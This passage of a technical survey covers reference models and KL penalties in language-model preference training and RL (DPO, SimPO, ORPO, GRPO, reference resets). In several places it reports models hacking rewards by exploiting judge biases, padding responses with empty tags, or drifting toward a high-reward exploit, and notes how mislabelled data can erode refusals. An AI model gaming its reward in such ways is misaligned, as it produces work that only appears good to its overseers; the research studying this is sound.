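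The judge can also repeat mistakes in the training data. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 scored the training responses and a GPT-4 model judged the results. A policy that learned to exploit GPT-4's biases would score higher on the benchmark even if its responses were no better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can be inconsistent and favour their own outputs, and that they did not check the results with human raters.

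These gaps matter most for methods that weaken the reference's influence. Suppose an SFT model has learned to refuse a dangerous request, but a careless label in the preference data favours the response that complies. The reference margin is then strongly negative. DPO would soon reduce the weight on that pair, so the reference would partly protect the refusal. Hybrid-DPO would set the margin to zero and keep pushing the policy toward compliance. The same rule would make the policy safer on a pair where the SFT model favours a harmful response and the label is correct. AlpacaEval probably would not detect either change. To learn which effect is larger, researchers would need to test the trained policies on harmful requests and check how many of the pairs with negative reference margins have labels that careful raters would agree with.

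## Training without a reference model

Some preference-training methods leave the reference model out of the loss, and many recent recipes for training reasoning models set the KL penalty to zero. The resulting policies often stay fairly close to where they started anyway, because other parts of training restrain them, such as length normalisation, small learning rates and training on the policy's own samples. Most of these slow the policy's movement without limiting how far it can eventually go.

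### ORPO and the likelihood term

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with a weakness of SFT. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred responses in a preference dataset, and the probability of the rejected responses rose as well. Their method, odds ratio preference optimization, adds a term that separates the two. Let *p*(*y*) be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so that log *p*(*y*) is its average log-probability per token. The loss is

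$$L = -\log p(y_+) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y_+)}{1 - p(y_+)} - \log \frac{p(y_-)}{1 - p(y_-)}\right)$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on the preferred response. The second raises the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so the SFT term dominates. For example, if the average log-probability per token is −1 nat for the preferred response and −1.5 for the rejected one, and λ is 0.1, the SFT term pushes up the preferred response's probability about 20 times as strongly as the second term does.

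The likelihood term thus keeps the policy close to the preferred responses instead of to a reference model. This keeps the text fluent if those responses are fluent, but the policy can still lose anything it learned earlier that the responses don't contain. If another model wrote the responses, the term also moves the policy toward that model.

ORPO's reported results were strong for early 2024. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters trained with ORPO scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr β, which was trained from the same base with DPO. The smaller Phi-2 scored 6.4% with ORPO and 0.8% with SFT followed by DPO. But the DPO baselines were weak, and the one for Llama 2 produced text that the judge could not evaluate.

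### SimPO and length normalisation

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped both the reference and the SFT term. Their loss compares average log-probabilities and requires the preferred response to lead by a target margin γ:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_+|} \log \pi(y_+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_-|} \log \pi(y_- \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in a response. β scales the comparison, as in DPO, but no longer penalizes divergence. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the target is for the preferred response to lead the rejected one by 0.5 nats per token. If it trails by 0.3 nats per token, the pair gets a weight of 0.83, which falls to 0.5 when the policy reaches the target. The weight doesn't depend on where the policy started, so SimPO avoids the premature satisfaction that can affect DPO.

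Length normalisation matters most to SimPO's performance. On a Mistral base model, SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.5%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. Without normalisation, SimPO fell to 11.9% and produced long, repetitive text. Without the target margin, it reached 16.8%. In DPO, the reference model partly corrects for length, because a long response has a low log-probability under both the policy and the reference, and the two largely cancel. This helps explain why Liu, Liu and Cohan got worse results and much longer responses when they removed DPO's reference and changed nothing else.

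Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) note in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that SimPO, like DPO without its reference, can be treated as using a uniform reference policy. Such a policy gives every token the same probability, so its average log-probability is the same for every response and cancels out of the loss. SimPO therefore removes the pretrained prior from the loss, though training still starts from a model that has it.

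Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the starting model stayed reasonably small even so. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the general robustness of language models to forgetting. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they warn that a policy could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate, since nothing in the loss prevents it. Dropping the reference model saves only about 20% of running time and 10% of memory compared with a standard DPO implementation, and a more careful implementation of DPO would need no more memory than SimPO.

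### How the methods compare after equal tuning

SimPO's largest reported advantage over DPO was 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, with Llama-3-8B. Gorbatovski and colleagues later repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and the same two training datasets. They searched at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. They also gave ORPO a separate SFT stage, dropped its likelihood term from the second stage, and added a β to scale its comparison of preferred and rejected responses. The scores below are win rates on Arena-Hard.

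| Method | Reference in the loss | Meng and colleagues | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| DPO | Yes | 15.9% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Yes | 17.8% | 19.1% |
| ORPO | No | 10.8% | 20.9% |
| SimPO | No | 23.4% | 21.5% |

SimPO's lead over DPO shrank to 2.5 points, and their confidence intervals, about ±2 points, overlap. ORPO went from well behind DPO to slightly ahead. On a simpler summarization task, all four methods won between 90% and 92% of comparisons.

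It did matter whether the loss compares the two responses with each other. Of four methods that score each response separately, the three with a reference reached only 15% to 17% on Arena-Hard, and the one without reached 13.5%. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that training with such methods is partly wasted on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't change the ranking. The gap appeared for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models but was unclear for a 3-billion-parameter one.

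ORPO's improvement also shows what its likelihood term had been doing. In a separate test on one dataset, ORPO scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when it trained the base model in one stage. Starting from an SFT model and keeping the likelihood term, it scored 13.4%. Without that term it scored 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the term was redundant because the comparison already contains the likelihood of the preferred response. That is true algebraically, but another part of the comparison offsets it. If the odds of both responses fall by the same factor, the comparison doesn't change. So once the explicit term is gone, the loss no longer keeps good responses likely. The SFT starting point and the learning rate have to do that, and the best learning rate for the second stage was a twentieth of the best rate for one-stage training. (The ranges they searched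 didn't overlap, so the exact ratio means little.)

The reference model seemed to help when SFT data was scarce, as DPO and IPO did better than the reference-free methods with only 1% to 5% of the data. But the researchers reused settings tuned on the full data, so the reference may only have made training less sensitive to bad settings. With 10% of the data, every method came within about 5% of its full-data score.

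For ordinary instruction following, leaving the reference model out of a well-tuned preference loss therefore makes little difference. These comparisons cover win rates and mathematics, but they don't test whether the policy keeps its earlier safety training.

### Why DAPO dropped the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, researchers first moved away from the reference model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Many recipes for such tasks build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest. The original version also subtracts a KL penalty.

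*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, on 17,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. They argued that RLHF is meant to adjust a model without changing it much, but learning to reason at length can change it a lot, so the restriction is unnecessary. This argument is weak by itself, because a model can also change a lot for the worse. A better reason to drop the penalty is that a rule that checks answers is usually harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less need to guard against exploitation.

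The paper doesn't measure the effect of removing the penalty. Its main table shows the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rising from 30% with basic GRPO to 50% after five changes, but removing the penalty isn't one of them.

DAPO kept two other restraints, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and the clipping rule from PPO. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set percentage above its value when the policy sampled the current batch. DAPO loosened this limit from 20% to 28% because it was keeping rare tokens from becoming more likely. At 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% has no effective limit. But the limit resets with each batch, so clipping slows the policy's movement without tying it to its starting point. A token could go from 1% to 50% in 16 batches at the 28% limit, or in 22 batches at the 20% limit.

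### When training collapsed without the penalty

In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, by contrast, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that training easily collapsed without a KL penalty. They used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL models, which take images and video as input, to answer questions such as how far apart two objects in a room are. With β = 0.0001, training was stable, and the 2-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 23.3% to 35.4%. Their evidence for the collapse is a single plot of the reward for correct formatting, and they suggest that the cause may be specific to this kind of task.

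The benefit from such a small coefficient is surprising. At β = 0.0001, a reward difference of 1 offsets 10,000 nats of divergence, so the penalty hardly changes which policy is optimal. It may have helped by changing the path of training. When every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and only the penalty still moves the policy. If a policy has broken down so badly that all its responses fail, even a tiny pull toward the reference could help it recover.

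The penalty did not stop reward hacking in the same project. When the researchers rewarded a format with an observation step, the model sometimes left the step out. When they added a reward for length, it padded its responses with empty tags. Liu and colleagues likewise saw severe hacking of judge models with and without a penalty.

How GRPO computes its penalty may matter too. For each sampled token, it uses

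$$\rho - \log \rho - 1, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}$$

Averaged over the policy's own samples, this equals the usual KL divergence from policy to reference. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the gradient GRPO computes from it is generally wrong, because GRPO omits a weight that accounts for how changes in the policy change the samples. Without that weight, the average gradient on fresh samples is the gradient of the forward KL, from reference to policy. As the three-response example showed, a forward KL penalty does little against rare exploits. Experiments that switch GRPO's penalty on and off are therefore weaker evidence about a correctly computed penalty than they seem.

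Zhang and colleagues' corrected method beat DAPO by up to 6 percentage points on AIME problems. The method also uses a different clipping rule and periodically updates the reference model, so the gain may not come from the penalty.

### What published recipes do

Developers have mostly moved toward dropping the penalty. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes several recipes from 2026, including TMax, which Lambert helped develop for agents that work in a computer terminal.

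| Recipe | Penalty toward a reference | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO (2025) | None | Learning to reason moves the policy far from its start | *DAPO* |
| Qwen2-VL for spatial reasoning (2025) | β = 0.0001 | Training collapsed without it | Liao and colleagues |
| Corrected policy gradient (2025) | Kept, with a reference that moves | Stability, with room to leave the starting point | Zhang and colleagues |
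| GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 (2025) | None | – | Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues |
| GLM-5 (2026) | None | Faster improvement | Lambert |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | None, and no reference model | – | Lambert |
| TMax (2026) | None | A small penalty made collapses milder but lowered the reward | Lambert |

Lambert lists Kimi K2 (2025) among the recipes with no penalty, but Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues say that its developers kept one. They may define the penalty differently, since a recipe can penalise distance from a recent version of the policy without using a fixed reference.

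Lambert thinks the trend arose because agents made a different kind of drift more urgent. An agent may take 20 or more turns to finish a task, and by then the policy in training may have changed from the version that began it. The software that generates text can also assign slightly different probabilities than the software that trains the model. TMax became unstable in tasks with more than ten turns but not in those with fewer than five. Newer recipes therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampling and training policies. Like clipping, this limits distance from a recent policy but not from the original one.

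### RL's Razor

When β = 0, nothing in the objective refers to the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if rewards are either 0 or 1, every policy that always earns the reward is then equally good, however different it is from the base model. Which of these policies training produces therefore depends on the training procedure.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning tends to reach a solution close to the original model. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty, and measured each one's performance on the new task and on unrelated earlier skills. As performance on the new task improved, the GRPO models kept nearly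 all their earlier skills, while the SFT models lost a substantial part of theirs.

Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time, and one keeps only its correct solutions. The distribution of those solutions is closer to the original model than any other policy that is always correct, with a KL divergence of log 5, or 1.6 nats. SFT on someone else's solution can move the model much further. If the model would write that solution once in a million tries, a policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the original. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy already produces, so it works with the nearby solutions.

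To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a simpler version that ignores wrong answers trained on the policy's own samples, while SFT and SimPO trained on fixed data. At the same accuracy, the first two had a much smaller KL divergence than SFT and SimPO. Learning from wrong answers made little difference. The result also qualifies Meng and colleagues' finding that SimPO stays close to its starting model. In this comparison, SimPO's good and bad responses all came from outside the model, whereas in half of Meng and colleagues' settings the starting model had generated them.

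Shenfeld and colleagues also claim that the KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. They showed this most clearly with a small image classifier that could label an even digit with any even digit and an odd digit with any odd one. A curve based on the forward KL explained 96% of the variation in the classifier's forgetting, while measures of how much its weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. SFT on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the language models, the curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

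Their theorem states that policy gradient methods converge to the policy closest to the starting policy among those that always earn the reward. It assumes a finite set of responses, a reward of 0 or 1, and a convex family of policies, meaning that the family contains every mixture of its members. The proof alternates between keeping only the rewarded responses and refitting the policy to them. Ordinary gradient steps behave somewhat differently because they favour responses that are already common. Suppose a simple policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10%, and wrong answers otherwise. The closest always-correct policy keeps the 3-to-1 ratio between the correct answers. With small gradient steps on one score per response, the ratio passes 20 to 1 by the time accuracy reaches 99%. The policy has then lost variety but is still close to the starting policy,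 with a KL divergence of about 1.0 nats compared with a minimum of 0.9 for that accuracy.

### How far the policy's own samples can be trusted

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) tested whether a KL penalty explains why reinforcement learning forgets less. For most models and tasks, GRPO had similar gains and similar forgetting with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). The exception was Llama models learning to follow precise instructions.

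The table shows percentage-point changes in accuracy. The gain is on the task the model was trained on, and the loss is the average across other tasks, including two safety tests. A negative loss means a slight improvement. A larger Llama model generated the SFT examples.

| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
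| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

One result from Chen and colleagues is hard to reconcile with RL's Razor. They also ran SFT on correct answers written by the starting model, which by the sampling argument are the closest target available, and the models still forgot a lot. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. Training on examples close to the original model can therefore still cause forgetting. One likely reason is that repeated training on a fixed sample fits those particular responses rather than the distribution they came from. A smaller learning rate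 also reduced forgetting, but it kept SFT from reaching the same accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

Training a model on its own samples doesn't ensure that it stays close to the starting model either, if the training target comes from a different distribution. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) studies a method in which a model writes its own responses, but a copy of the model with extra information in its prompt supplies the target for each token. The paper proves that this method generally moves the model further from the starting model than necessary to reach the same success rate.

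SFT also does better when its examples suit the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that after SFT on solutions from a larger Qwen model, a Qwen model forgot far less than a Gemma model. The Qwen model also beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on one test of difficult science questions. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, given enough data from a suitable source. Reinforcement learning may therefore have done better in the earlier studies partly because the SFT examples were a poor match for the model.

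### What still limits the policy

With the penalty in place, a response becomes more likely than an alternative only if its reward is higher by more than β times the log of the reference odds against it. Removing the penalty removes that margin, so a good answer or an exploit needs only a higher reward than the behavior it replaces, however common that behavior was in the reference model.

In the three-response example, the exploit starts at 0.1% but has a reward of 3, against 1 for the good answer. With one adjustable score per response and no penalty, the good answer's score at first rises about 77 times as fast as the exploit's, so the policy learns the good answer first. Once the policy gives that answer nearly every time, the average reward is close to 1 and the good answer's score almost stops rising. The exploit still earns 2 more than average, so its probability keeps growing until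 the policy produces it almost every time. Sampling from the policy protects against the exploit only while the exploit is too rare to appear in a batch, and a batch the size of DAPO's, with 8,192 responses, would contain about eight exploits at the start.

A policy trained without a penalty can become very good and then get worse as training continues. Small learning rates and clipping delay the decline, but the number of training steps determines where the policy ends up. This matters little if the checker is nearly perfect, because there may be no exploit worth finding. With a learned reward model or a judge, choosing when to stop is as important as choosing β is in training with a penalty.

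Rare good behaviour is also at risk. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* notes that a batch of the policy's own samples can miss something the model learned earlier, and the update then does nothing to preserve it. If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 responses, a batch of 8,192 misses it 44% of the time. The paper proposes mixing some older samples into each batch and reweighting them. A KL penalty estimated from the policy's samples would miss the same rare behaviour, and it covers only the prompts in the training data. If a model trains only on mathematics, neither approach directly protects its refusals.

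Developers who drop the penalty can still keep a copy of the starting model and measure how far the policy has moved from it. Lambert shows a run with β = 0 on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. Lambert considers this pattern healthy and treats a very large divergence as a likely sign of a bug or a broken model.

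## Moving the reference during training

Some recipes keep the KL penalty but update the reference as the policy changes. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves at any one time, without tying it to where it started. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out that classical PPO usually uses the policy's previous version as the reference, while alignment training almost always uses the initial SFT model. Moving the reference can make training much more effective, and in one summarization experiment it beat every fixed penalty. But if the reference moves enough times, the effect is close to having no penalty.

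### Three ways to move the reference

The simplest way to move the reference is to reset it. The policy trains for a while with the usual penalty, and then the algorithm copies the policy's weights into the reference. This brings the divergence back to zero, and training continues until the next reset.

A running average moves the reference a little after every training step:

$$\text{new reference} = \alpha \times \text{policy} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{old reference}$$

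The formula applies to the models' weights. At α = 0 the reference never moves, and at α = 1 it becomes a copy of the policy after every step. If the policy moves steadily, the reference trails it by (1 − α)/α steps, so at α = 0.6 it is less than one step behind.

A third way is to use two references at once. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalise distance from both the SFT model π₀ and the most recent policy π_t, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

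$$\beta\,\big(w\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + (1 - w)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)\big)$$

This is provably equivalent to a single penalty toward a reference proportional to π₀^*w* π_t^(1−*w*). As the policy improves, this blended reference moves toward high-scoring responses, but the original model always has some influence on it.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, PPO with both penalties beat ordinary PPO in 58.5% of comparisons, or 60.4% when it also used clipping, according to a 72-billion-parameter judge model. PPO with both penalties also reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence. No policy can exceed the reward of the ordinary objective's exact optimum at a given divergence, so ordinary PPO must have fallen short of that optimum.

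### Trust Region DPO

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) applied resets and running averages to DPO. The resulting method, Trust Region DPO, is named after methods that search for improvements only within a small region around the current solution.

In DPO, the weight on a pair falls as the policy margin rises above the reference margin. A reset makes the two margins equal, so every pair's weight returns to 0.5. In the earlier example of premature satisfaction, the policy still ranked the pair wrongly, but the weight had already fallen to 0.119. A reset would restore it, and training would keep pushing toward the right order. A reset would also restore the weight on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so the loss would no longer limit how large margins become. With a running average at α = 0.6,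 the reference follows the policy so closely that the weights should rarely move far from 0.5.

Gorbatovski and colleagues give a different reason for moving the reference. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which raises the probability of text that nobody rated. As the weights fall, the loss surface flattens, which they suggest makes the drift hard to reverse. In the artificial task where Rafailov and colleagues had seen this drift, both versions of Trust Region DPO moved probability onto the preferred sequences instead.

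They then trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, one that had only been through SFT and one that Meta had already aligned. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Method and reference | SFT model, AlpacaEval 2 | SFT model, Arena-Hard | Aligned model, AlpacaEval 2 | Aligned model, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed | 18.2% | 15.9% | 40.3% | 32.6% |
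| DPO, running average | 27.3% | 21.3% | 43.5% | 34.7% |
| DPO, resets | 27.7% | 20.2% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| IPO, fixed | 14.4% | 17.8% | 35.6% | 30.5% |
| IPO, running average | 29.5% | 19.4% | 43.6% | 33.8% |
| IPO, resets | 28.1% | 21.1% | 42.6% | 34.5% |

The gains on AlpacaEval 2 are large for the SFT model, but the fixed-reference scores came from Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper, not new runs. When some of the same researchers later tuned ordinary DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 19.0% on Arena-Hard, close to the moving-reference scores here. Results on smaller Pythia models were also uneven. On Reddit summaries, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with resets won 49.4% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 41.0%. With a running average, it won 40.0% and lost 47.8%.

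### Longer training and the dispute over new abilities

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers used resets to keep a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model improving over a long period of reinforcement learning. They trained it with GRPO on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic and instruction following, using about 16,000 GPU hours and a β of 0.0001. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. They argue that the KL term can otherwise come to dominate the loss as the policy moves away from the reference, which limits further learning.

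The final model improved on its starting point by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The clearest evidence that resets helped comes from early in training. Validation scores were falling at the end of the first run, then began to improve after a reset that left the other settings unchanged. Later resets coincided with other changes, such as sampling more responses per problem. Resetting the optimizer may also have contributed, since a β of 0.0001 is a very weak penalty.

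Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single try, but their base models did better when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at *k* = 128 than its trained version did. In another run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Training had caused what researchers call sharpening: the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but lost some that it used to solve occasionally.

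A fixed reference did not prevent the drop in pass@*k*. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with β = 0.001, accuracy on a single try stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower. This is surprising because the objective should never reduce pass@*k*. If rewards are either right or wrong, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor and makes wrong answers less likely, so it solves each training problem more often than the reference does for any *k*. The loss must therefore come from how training approaches the optimum.

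NVIDIA's results don't settle the dispute, because sharpening also produces gains on a single try. Comparing the trained model with its starting point over hundreds of tries would be a better test. Yue and colleagues studied open models of up to 32 billion parameters and left open whether longer training would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model.

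Another way to limit sharpening is to keep the reference fixed and vary β from problem to problem. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study a policy that earns its reward by solving a problem at least once in *k* tries. They prove that its optimum is the same as under the ordinary objective with a penalty strength of

$$\frac{\beta}{k\,(1 - p^*)^{k-1}}$$

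where *p*\* is the optimal policy's success rate on that problem. With *k* = 4, the penalty is 250 times as strong as β on a problem with a success rate of 90%, and about a third as strong as β on one with a rate of 10%. Training then concentrates on the harder problem, where there is more to learn.

### How coverage can collapse while reward rises

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show how reinforcement learning can lose good responses that the base model already produces. They measure a policy's coverage by the average number of samples needed to get one best response:

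$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best responses} \mid x)}\right]$$

A smaller number means better coverage. If a model gives a best response half the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another, the average is 51 samples, and the harder prompt accounts for almost all of them.

In one constructed case, the base model gives the best response at least one time in six, but training makes that response exponentially rare before its probability recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout. The proof uses exact gradients, so unlucky sampling does not cause the drop.

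A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model gives the best response, with a reward of 1, 10% of the time and a decent response, with a reward of 0.9, 40% of the time. The remaining 50% is spread over many thousands of responses with a reward of 0. If the model has one adjustable score per response, the decent response's score initially rises about three times as fast as the best one's, because the decent response is four times as common. Both scores rise, but the best response soon loses probability to the decent one. By the time the average reward has risen from 0.46 to 0.87, the best response's probability has fallen from 10% to about 1%. This makes its updates even smaller, and without a penalty its probability falls below one in 100 billion before it starts to recover.

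A KL penalty toward the base model favors the best response more as it becomes rarer. But for the optimal policy to give the best response nine times as often as the decent one, β has to be as small as about 0.028. At that strength, when the best response has fallen to 1%, the penalty adds only about 0.09 to the best response's reward advantage of 0.1. This added incentive grows with the logarithm of how rare the response has become, while the updates shrink in direct proportion to its probability. A stronger penalty would protect coverage but prevent most of the improvement. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the best response only 15% of the time and the decent one 56%.

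Resets allow a strong penalty without this limit. Each round at β = 1 has a target close to its reference and multiplies the odds of the best response over the decent one by about 1.1. After 36 rounds, those odds have gone from 1 to 4 to about 9 to 1. If each round reaches its target, the best response becomes more common every time, so its updates never fade away. Huang and colleagues show that after *t* such rounds

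$$\text{highest possible reward} - \text{average reward} \le \frac{\beta \log C_{\text{base}}}{t}$$

A nearly identical bound holds if each round only comes close to its target, and the policy then also keeps giving best responses at least half as often as the base model on most prompts. This is a demanding condition, since in the example each of the 36 rounds would have to end within about 0.0000003 nats of its target. According to Huang and colleagues, developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round, so the guarantee may not apply to their training.

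The full results, which also bound the number of samples and training steps, further assume that the policy is a simple function of fixed features, that only the weights on those features can be adjusted, and that the reward is linear in the same features. The theory also treats each response as a single choice, so it doesn't cover agents that act over many turns.

The method behind Kimi K1.5 and K2, which Huang and colleagues also analyse, has no separate penalty term. It trains β log(π/π_t) to match each response's reward minus the average reward, where π is the policy being trained and π_t is a recent version of it. This keeps the policy close to that recent version but not to the original model. That may be why sources disagree about whether K2 kept a KL penalty.

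### How small moves add up

The theory assumes the reward is accurate, so it counts the highest-scoring response as the best. If the proxy reward is flawed, that response may exploit the flaw.

Ackermann and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both derive where repeated resets lead. If every round reaches its optimum, each multiplies every response's probability by exp(*r*/β) and then normalises. After *i* rounds,

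$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{i\, r(y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta / i}\right)$$

So *i* rounds at strength β produce the same policy as one round at strength β/*i* with the original reference. The table shows this for the three-response example at β = 1.

| | Original reference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
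| Bad habit | 70% | 46% | 21% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Good answer | 29.9% | 53% | 67% | 41% | 9% |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 1% | 12% | 55% | 91% |
| *KL from the current reference (nats)* | – | *0.14* | *0.26* | *0.55* | *0.31* |
| *KL from the original reference (nats)* | – | *0.14* | *0.87* | *3.4* | *6.0* |

The number of rounds now controls how far the model moves from its pretrained distribution, as β does when the reference is fixed. Stopping after two rounds gives the good answer about as often as the best fixed β would, but after four rounds the exploit makes up 91% of responses. The resets have greatly increased coverage of the highest-scoring response, but that response is the exploit.

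A developer who monitored only the penalty would have little warning that the policy was moving far from the original. The divergence from the current reference never exceeds 0.55 nats, and the divergences from the four rounds add up to only about 1.3 nats, although the policy ends 6.0 nats from the original. Small KL divergences between successive policies don't limit the divergence between the first and last. The same thing can happen without deliberate resets if training has several stages and each uses the previous stage's final model as its reference.

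### Why resets still worked for summaries

Ackermann and colleagues tested reference resets on summaries of Reddit posts before turning to gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients in the training objective. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained proxy reward models on about 278,000 pairs of summaries that it had labelled. They then trained policies with a variant of GRPO, usually resetting the reference model every 200 steps. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model scored each policy's summaries above the dataset's reference summaries.

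| Policy | SFT only | DPO | Trust Region DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference during training raised the smaller Pythia model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, which put it ahead of a model almost three times its size trained with a fixed reference. No fixed β matched the true reward the smaller model reached with resets. Resets made no real difference to the larger Qwen model, and Trust Region DPO did about as well as ordinary DPO.

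The researchers also tested the β/*i* result directly by comparing five rounds at β = 0.3 with one long round at β = 0.06, which should end at the same policy. After 1,200 steps, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the one with resets had a much higher true reward. In another test, they kept the original reference and lowered the penalty to β/*i* in round *i*. This gives each round the same target that resets would, assuming the earlier rounds reached theirs. This schedule worked better than any constant β but not as well as resets.

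These results are compatible with the formula because it describes only where exact optimisation would end. The optimal policy is unique, so two runs with different true rewards cannot both have reached it. The runs took different paths during training. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient grew just after each reset and then shrank as the reward levelled off. The reward model's errors on the policy's own responses also shrank. They think that each round settles in a flat region where the reward model is fairly accurate, and that the new reference then keeps the policy near it. Longer rounds worked better, which fits this explanation. Coverage collapse alone would not explain the result, because avoiding it should have raised the proxy reward, and the proxy rewards were similar.

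The experiment also stopped well before the penalty became negligible. Five or six rounds at β = 0.3 correspond to a fixed β of 0.06 or 0.05, which is within the range the researchers tried for the fixed penalty. In the three-response example, this is more like stopping after two rounds than after four.

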